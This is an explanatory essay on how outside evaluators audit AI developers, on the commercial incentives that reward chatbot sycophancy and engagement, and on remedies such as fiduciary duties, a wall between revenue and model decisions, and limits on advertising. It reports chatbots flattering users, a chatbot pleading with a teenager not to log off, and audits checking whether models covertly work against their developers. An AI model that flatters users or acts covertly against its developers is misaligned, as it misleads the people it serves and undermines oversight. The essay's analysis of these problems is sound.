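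Anthropic now has three tiers of access for outside evaluators, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. Those in the third also get access like an employee's. METR is in the third tier, and six of its people have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

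METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Excluding customer data protects users' privacy but limits what METR could learn about sycophancy. Anthropic's study of personal guidance found sycophancy in real conversations, and any user ratings might also count as customer data.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length:

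- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, beginning with whether training gave them an incentive to.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, using saved versions of the model and records of its training.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on the alignment evaluations and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
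- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo's assignment is the closest yet to an outside audit of a chatbot company's training objective. Apollo will see relevant training data, saved versions of the model and records of changes to training, and it plans to publish a report on training incentives. But it is looking for incentives to subvert the developer's intentions, and a chatbot that flatters people to bring them back may be doing what its developer intended. None of the four assignments is specifically about rewards for approval or return visits.

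Critics point out that this isn't the access Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, notes in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that the industry has no standards for embedded assessments yet. The company says it expects to deepen the relationships over time and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list.

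In October, METR itself proposed a higher standard, saying that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure, including training code, comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. An auditor would need about that much access to run the test with 1,000 pairs.

### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It sets out four layers of control, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company will monitor its models and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator will also check the monitoring, and a board committee will receive the results.

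Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it covers monitoring of models' alignment during training, but doesn't name a common auditor or a method of testing. The outside auditor checks whether the controls and monitoring work as intended. A company could have excellent monitoring for hacking and biological weapons, pass its audit, and still give user approval too much weight in training.

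| Arrangement | Access | Who pays | Are reward signals in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documentation; tests and source code if the Commission needs them | Developer for the documentation | Yes, though possibly only in general terms |
| Digital Services Act | Relevant data, premises and staff | Platform | Yes, where ranking affects compliance |
| METR at Anthropic | Much like an employee's | METR takes no fee | Potentially |
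| OpenAI's assessors | Selected models, data, code and staff | OpenAI supplies computing and tools; METR takes no fee | Partly, for incentives to subvert |
| White House accord | For each company and auditor to agree | Left open | Not specifically |

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and an evaluator who upsets a company may not be given access again. Financial ties add to the problem. Anthropic will pay its first announced embedded evaluator, Accenture, directly for its work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

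METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. In August, METR reported about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it doesn't need the companies' money, but it still needs their permission for access.

METR has nevertheless disagreed with Anthropic. Anthropic's August risk report covered the danger of AI systems automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish this disagreement. One such disagreement is modest evidence of independence, but it is better evidence than a series of reviews that all agree with the company.

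What an audit can verify also depends on whether employees are willing to talk to evaluators. In the autumn, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI attributes the dismissals to violations of its policies on sensitive information and disputes one researcher's account of fear among the remaining staff. Whoever is right, an engineer who knows that a reward is flawed may now hesitate to tell an evaluator.

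### Trade secrets

A company's reward signals and training data are among the things its competitors most want to see. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control on October 5 over what evaluators could publish, although Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic replied that this account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek approval over the full text of reports.

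METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much a company can redact even when it gives an evaluator extensive access. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster.

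That defence is reasonable for research methods that speed up AI development, but weaker when the question is whether a reward favours flattery. An auditor could report that the flattering answer scored higher in 700 of 1,000 pairs without revealing the reward code, the weights or the training data. This would tell the public whether training encourages flattery while giving competitors almost no information about how to build a better model.

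Readers would still have to trust her figure. METR can disclose that redactions took place and whether its findings depended on them, and OpenAI's terms let Apollo explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Those terms also bar Apollo from publishing what an employee has told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

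The Digital Services Act handles secrecy differently, by letting platforms remove confidential information from the audit report they publish but requiring them to give regulators the complete version. The public still can't check the evidence, but regulators can, and they have the power to impose fines.

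## Whether commercial incentives win regardless of pressure

A regulator can read every page of an audit and still fail to change a company's training objective if the old one earns more than the fines cost. Some critics think this will always happen, so developers will train for engagement whatever users, courts and legislatures do. Their argument has five premises:

1. A developer earns more when people use its product more.
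2. What makes people use the product more departs from what is good for them.
3. Users can't detect the departure.
4. Penalties are smaller than the gains, or come much later.
5. If one developer abstains, its competitors take its customers.

The conclusion follows only where all five hold for the same behaviour. A chatbot that pleads with a teenager not to log off may increase use and harm her, but her parents can read the transcript and sue. Excessive praise for a cover letter is much harder to detect, and hardly anyone could sue over it, so the argument is strongest there. The conclusion is also too strong, because courts and legislatures can change the size and timing of the penalties.

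### Who pays for extra use

Anthropic sells no advertising, but its revenue still rises with use. In the first half of 2026, it earned $16.3 billion from metered use and subscriptions, fourteen times as much as a year earlier, according to Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026). Metered use, which is billed by the amount consumed, brought in $13.1 billion of that, according to Digiday's *Anthropic's ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* (2026). About 80% of Anthropic's income therefore grows with each extra task, unlike income from flat-fee subscriptions.

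But customers who pay by usage have a reason to check what they are buying. If one coding assistant fixes a bug for $2 and another charges $4 for the same fix because it writes twice as much, a company that fixes 10,000 bugs a month will notice the extra $20,000 and switch to the cheaper one. Many of Anthropic's customers can cut their use or leave at short notice, according to Digiday's *Anthropic says no to ads but Wall Street may have other ideas*. A developer that padded its model's work would therefore risk losing the whole account.

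But business customers are better protected against waste than against flattery, because the person using the assistant often isn't the one who pays for it. An employee who likes hearing that her sales plan is excellent may use the assistant more, and her employer sees only a modest bill and satisfied staff until the plan fails. Revenue rises with use, but a developer can profit from useless or harmful use only where the customer can't easily check the work.

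### What users notice

The Stanford-led study in Science found that people preferred and trusted a chatbot that left them less willing to apologise. That supports the premise that what keeps users engaged differs from what is good for them, but some users would disagree. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with 11.2 million members, and used 73 keywords related to sycophancy to find discussions from the second half of 2025. Positive feelings about sycophancy appeared in about 10% of the discussions and serious concerns in about 9.5%, though these are rough estimates from word lists.

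In some of the positive posts, people said that ChatGPT's validation had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis. They may be right, although they can't know how well a kind but more candid chatbot would have done. Noshin and colleagues conclude that developers should adapt affirmation to the context instead of eliminating it. So engagement and users' interests conflict only on some questions, but a developer that rewards approval everywhere will train the model to flatter on those questions too.

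Users in the study tested ChatGPT for sycophancy by giving it deliberately bad business ideas, asking the same question with a different slant, putting the same prompt to Claude or Gemini, or pretending to be somebody else. The woman with the cover letter could run a similar test by presenting it as a rival's and asking why an employer might reject it, but she would need to be suspicious already. We can't estimate from the study how many users notice sycophancy, because people who believed the praise had no reason to post about it.

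Users' memories are a less reliable test. One user recalled the April release of GPT-4o as objective and later versions as too agreeable, which is nearly the reverse of OpenAI's account of 2025. Users also disagreed about causes. In about one discussion in 2,000, users blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback. Others suspected a deliberate plan to keep subscribers, or blamed the way people wrote their prompts. Although users could detect the flattery, they had no way to check what OpenAI had rewarded.

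A developer's revenue depends more on what users do next. About 8% of the discussions concerned custom instructions to make ChatGPT more critical. Some people learned to skip the compliments, one switched to xAI's Grok, and another stopped using AI for personal conversations. Only users who leave or cut back reduce the company's revenue. Those who change their own settings remain customers, and the default stays flattering for everyone else.

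However, the GPT-4o backlash showed that not every user has to notice flattery for it to provoke objections. The premise that users don't notice is therefore false for blatant flattery, but probably true for most people when a chatbot agrees with one side of a quarrel.

### When the penalty arrives

Even a large penalty may not deter a company if it comes late. Suppose an objective earns an extra $g$ a year until a judgment of $L$ arrives in year $T$, with probability $p$. If the company discounts future money at a rate $r$, the judgment outweighs the gains only if

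$$\frac{pL}{(1+r)^T} > \sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{g}{(1+r)^t}$$

In an invented example, a company gains $1 billion a year from a practice, has a 50% chance of losing in court and uses a discount rate of 10%. A judgment after eight years would have to exceed about $23 billion to outweigh the expected gains. After two years, $4.2 billion would be enough. A legislature that wants to change training can therefore speed up cases or make early injunctions easier to get, as well as raise fines. Meta's settlement over teenagers could cost it $17 billion, but Meta had already profited from Instagram for more than a decade, and it can spread the payments over another ten years.

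Anthropic's IPO filing warns investors that people could sue over harm its models cause, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. This is weak evidence that penalties affect training, because companies selling shares routinely list everything that might go wrong. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports a more revealing warning, that a serious incident involving any company's model could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry. If so, Anthropic could be hurt by a competitor's recklessness, which gives it a selfish reason to want rules that bind everyone.

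The premise about penalties holds best for everyday flattery and is weakest for deaths and public embarrassment. The GPT-4o update embarrassed OpenAI publicly well before the company could have earned much from it.

### Two promises in one February

Anthropic made one promise and dropped another in February 2026, and the pair tests whether competition punishes a developer that abstains.

Vice quotes Anthropic's original safety pledge "not to train or deploy models unless" it had put adequate safeguards in place. The version of its safety policy that took effect on February 24 removed the commitment to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Similarly, thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the October filing to mean that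 Anthropic won't slow development on its own. Anthropic did pause some training for several weeks that summer, so competition didn't rule out every pause, but it did lead the company to withdraw a standing promise that could have made it lose its competitive position.

On February 4, Anthropic made a new pledge to keep ads out of Claude and announced a Super Bowl commercial aimed at competitors, according to Axios' *Anthropic pledges ad-free Claude, with a Super Bowl shot at ChatGPT* (2026). In *Claude is a space to think*, the company ruled out sponsored links beside conversations, answers influenced by advertisers, and product placements users hadn't asked for. It argued that even ads kept separate from the answers would give it a reason to optimise for time spent and return visits, although the most useful conversation might be a short one. It also warned that advertising incentives tend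 to expand once they become part of revenue targets.

Anthropic hasn't obviously lost customers by not running ads. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put it ahead of OpenAI and xAI, largely because it focused early on business customers. Those customers weren't going to see ads anyway, so the pledge cost Anthropic little and won it publicity. The two promises together suggest that a company can keep a commitment under competition if it has another way to earn money, but they don't show that a company dependent on free users could do the same.

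Digiday doubts that Anthropic's pledge not to run ads will last now that it is a listed company. Netflix dismissed advertising for years, then introduced it in 2022 after losing subscribers. Anthropic has about $895 billion in computing and infrastructure commitments, some running to 2045, which is more than 13 years of revenue at its current rate. It also pays to serve free users who may never subscribe. The pledge lets Anthropic revisit the decision as long as it is open about its reasons.

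However, ordinary shareholders can't vote for ads. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that they will have no voice in how Anthropic is run because its seven founders keep control. Thezvi adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust Anthropic set up to protect its mission. The pledge therefore depends heavily on what a few people decide in a bad year. It also covers only advertising, so Anthropic could keep it while training Claude to be more agreeable. Anthropic has already reduced pushback in one model to make it more pleasant.

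### Money in politics

Companies can also try to influence the rules that set the penalties, though not always to weaken them. Leading the Future, a group of political committees launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, opposes candidates who favour strict state AI laws. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

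In September 2026, OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. A company may sincerely want such rules because they make its competitors bear the same costs. But it may also prefer one mild national law to fifty stricter state laws. The Los Angeles Times argues that the system the big AI companies have proposed amounts to self-regulation.

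A proposal affects training objectives only if it covers them. Strict rules on cyberattacks or biological weapons could cost developers a great deal without changing how training rewards user approval. California's legislators left the incentive to increase use mostly intact when they dropped the engagement clause from SB 243, though that doesn't prove that lobbying persuaded them.

### Can a better objective fix the problem?

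Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, doubts an assumption made so far, that developers could repair their objectives if they wanted to. She writes mainly about social media feeds, which learn from clicks, views and shares. People's quick emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than their considered judgements, so the feeds learn mostly from those reactions. What the feeds show people affects what they do next, which becomes new training data. Across millions of users, small biases can grow into widespread political hostility.

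Lerman concludes that more data, better predictions and greater openness won't solve the problem. She argues that adding terms for properties such as stable preferences or a diversity of views to an engagement objective won't solve it either, because these properties depend on how the whole system develops over time. Protecting them requires limits on the optimisation itself.

A small model shows where she has a point. Let $x$ be how provocative a feed is, $ax$ the engagement it gets, and $x^2/2$ the harm it does. If the platform gives harm a weight of $\lambda$, it maximises

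$$ax - \lambda\frac{x^2}{2}$$

which gives $x = a/\lambda$. When $a$ and $\lambda$ are both 1, $x$ is 1 and the harm is 0.5. Now suppose people get used to provocative posts and begin to react to them more, so $a$ rises to 2. The feed becomes twice as provocative and does four times the harm, although nobody changed the weight. A limit of 0.5 on harm would have kept $x$ at 1.

But the platform could get the same result by raising $\lambda$ to 2. Safe RLHF enforces its limit in a similar way, by adjusting the weight on safety during training. In this model, adding a term repairs the objective as long as someone keeps measuring the harm and updating the weight. A limit needs the same measurement, so neither method will protect people if nobody can measure how a feed changes their preferences over several years.

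The evidence also suggests that Lerman's claim is too strong. She cites large field experiments in which redesigned feeds modestly reduced polarisation without substantially reducing engagement, though she considers such changes limited in scope. Facebook also had a partial remedy for false content, but was reluctant to extend it if doing so worsened another measure. That looks more like unwillingness to accept a trade-off than proof that no remedy is possible.

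A similar feedback loop might develop with chatbots if praise made people less tolerant of criticism and they then rated candid answers lower. Experiments with a single conversation, like those of Cheng and colleagues, can't show whether this happens.

### When the costs start to show

In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) are more hopeful. They want developers to train for competence, within limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that approval cannot override. They admit that the market may select against this approach, since people already choose media designed for engagement despite its harms.

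Kazeev and Phan have two replies. First, the answers that win side-by-side comparisons during training aren't necessarily what sells best in a finished product, and developers themselves treat the resulting sycophancy as a defect. Second, what's profitable can change. If flattering AI damages people's judgement and their trust in institutions, that harm may create enough pressure to make a different kind of training worthwhile.

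OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o supports both replies, because flattery that had done well in tests embarrassed the company enough to make it worth training away. But that embarrassment was easy to see and hurt OpenAI itself. When a chatbot wrongly takes a user's side, the person harmed may be a friend who never gets an apology and isn't a customer. Kazeev and Phan say that costs could shift the market, but not how large they would have to be or how long it would take. Facebook's staff could measure some of the harm from its ranking for years, and that wasn't enough by itself to change the ranking.

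Rewarding results instead of approval would create other problems. Kazeev and Phan point out that patients may follow a treatment more faithfully if they are overconfident in it. A model rewarded only for patients' health could therefore learn to exaggerate. For this reason, they want honesty to be a limit that training can't trade away, even for a result that benefits the user.

### Changing the incentive itself

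A legislature or company could try to remove the reason for choosing a bad objective instead of penalizing the choice. One proposal is to treat developers as fiduciaries. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or lawyer, must use their power over another person's affairs for that person's benefit. In 2016, the law professor Jack Balkin proposed similar duties for online companies that hold people's data. He argued that these duties could be compatible with the First Amendment, much as a state can stop a doctor from misusing what patients tell her.

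Lange applies the idea to AI assistants that people rely on over time and sets out duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour. The table shows what these duties and two other remedies would mean for the people who train a model.

| Remedy | What the training team would do differently | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Stop return visits and revenue from shaping rewards or the choice between models | Courts or a regulator, if the law recognised the duty |
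| Care | Look for harms that build up over months, and retrain when they appear | A regulator or independent reviewer with access to monitoring data |
| Good faith | Record why it is changing a model's character, and offer alternatives where possible | A regulator or court that can read those records |
| Candour | Train against flattery, and give notice of important changes with reasons | A regulator, using tests and published notices |
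| A wall between revenue and model decisions | Choose rewards and models without seeing revenue or retention figures | The board if voluntary; a court or outside auditor if a settlement requires it |
| Limits on advertising | Nothing directly, though managers would have less reason to ask for longer conversations | A consumer protection agency |

The duty of loyalty would change most. Under existing fiduciary principles, Lange explains, a company must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can. If it can't, it must prevent the conflict from affecting its judgement, and if it can't do that either, it must stop the activity. A user wouldn't have to prove harm, just as a trustee breaches her duty by investing a client's money in her own venture even if the investment succeeds.

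Lange doubts that developers can yet neutralise the conflict of interest when they optimise for engagement. A financial adviser's commission is separate from her advice, but training a chatbot for return visits teaches it to give the advice that brings users back. Until engineers can separate the advice from the incentive, a strict court would have to forbid optimising for engagement. The same could apply to training on user ratings that a developer knew rewarded flattery.

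Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised Balkin's proposal in 2019. They argued that a company whose profits depend on users' attention can't be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. They also questioned how anyone would enforce the duties across a huge platform, and feared that a respectable legal label would take the place of stronger measures, such as competition rules. Lange replies by limiting the duties to assistants that people rely on over time, and by presenting the duties as an addition to regulation. This makes the proposal more manageable, but it doesn't remove the conflict between the interests of users and shareholders.

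That conflict is somewhat weaker at Anthropic. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists it as a Delaware public benefit corporation. The directors of such a company must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over that balance, so users can't sue just because they think Anthropic put revenue ahead of their interests.

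The duty of good faith could slow down improvements. Lange describes a developer that makes its assistant push back more because it believes users will be better off, even though it expects engagement to fall, and that announces the change in advance. Lange still considers this a breach, because users who had built a working relationship with the old assistant hadn't authorised the developer to decide what was good for them. People who wanted GPT-4o back might share this complaint. OpenAI could answer that Lange counts flattery itself as a breach of candour, so training it away gives users something they were already owed. It could also let users choose the assistant's tone, as it later did, while still requiring the assistant to be honest.

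### Building a wall

A company could separate revenue from model decisions without waiting for new fiduciary law. In a November brief, Georgetown Law (2025) recommended this separation, along with pay rules that don't reward executives for keeping users through sycophancy. The three former federal officials who wrote the brief thought companies were unlikely to adopt such measures on their own because doing so might conflict with how they make money.

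Suppose a team has to choose between a candid model that brings 40% of new users back the next week and a flattering one that brings back 42%. If a wall hid those figures from the team, it would choose by accuracy and tests of advice. But if the team could still see thumbs-up ratings, it might choose the flattering model anyway. A useful wall therefore has to hide approval ratings too, or at least stop them from outweighing tests of whether the advice was good. The chief executive, who isn't bound by the wall, can also replace a team whose models lose users.

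In 2003, ten large Wall Street firms accused of letting banking business influence their research agreed to pay about $1.4 billion and to stop their investment bankers from influencing analysts' reports and pay. Regulators could enforce those terms, and a court could write similar ones into a settlement with a chatbot company. Meta's weak correction of job and credit ads suggests that voluntary terms would do less.

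### Limiting advertising

A limit on advertising would be easier to enforce because anyone can see an ad. It would make each extra message a user sends worth less to the developer, but it wouldn't change what the model had already learned. Metered fees and subscriptions would still give the company a reason to encourage use. An American law would also have to survive a free-speech challenge, since the First Amendment gives advertising some protection.

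The limit would need to cover more than banners and sponsored links. Anthropic wants Claude to help people find and buy products, as long as the user, not an advertiser, starts the process. Shirley Marschall, an advertising technology expert quoted by Digiday, expects sellers to pay for a place in such recommendations. A commission on a hotel booking could influence an answer as much as an ad would, and the user might never know about the commission. To enforce a limit on commissions, a regulator would have to read the company's contracts and check whether its training rewarded the model for favouring the hotels that paid.

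A complete ban would also probably lead OpenAI to give free users fewer messages or a cheaper model. A legislature could instead let companies show ads but forbid them to choose ads based on what a user has said. This would protect privacy and leave some money for free access, but companies would still earn more from each extra message.
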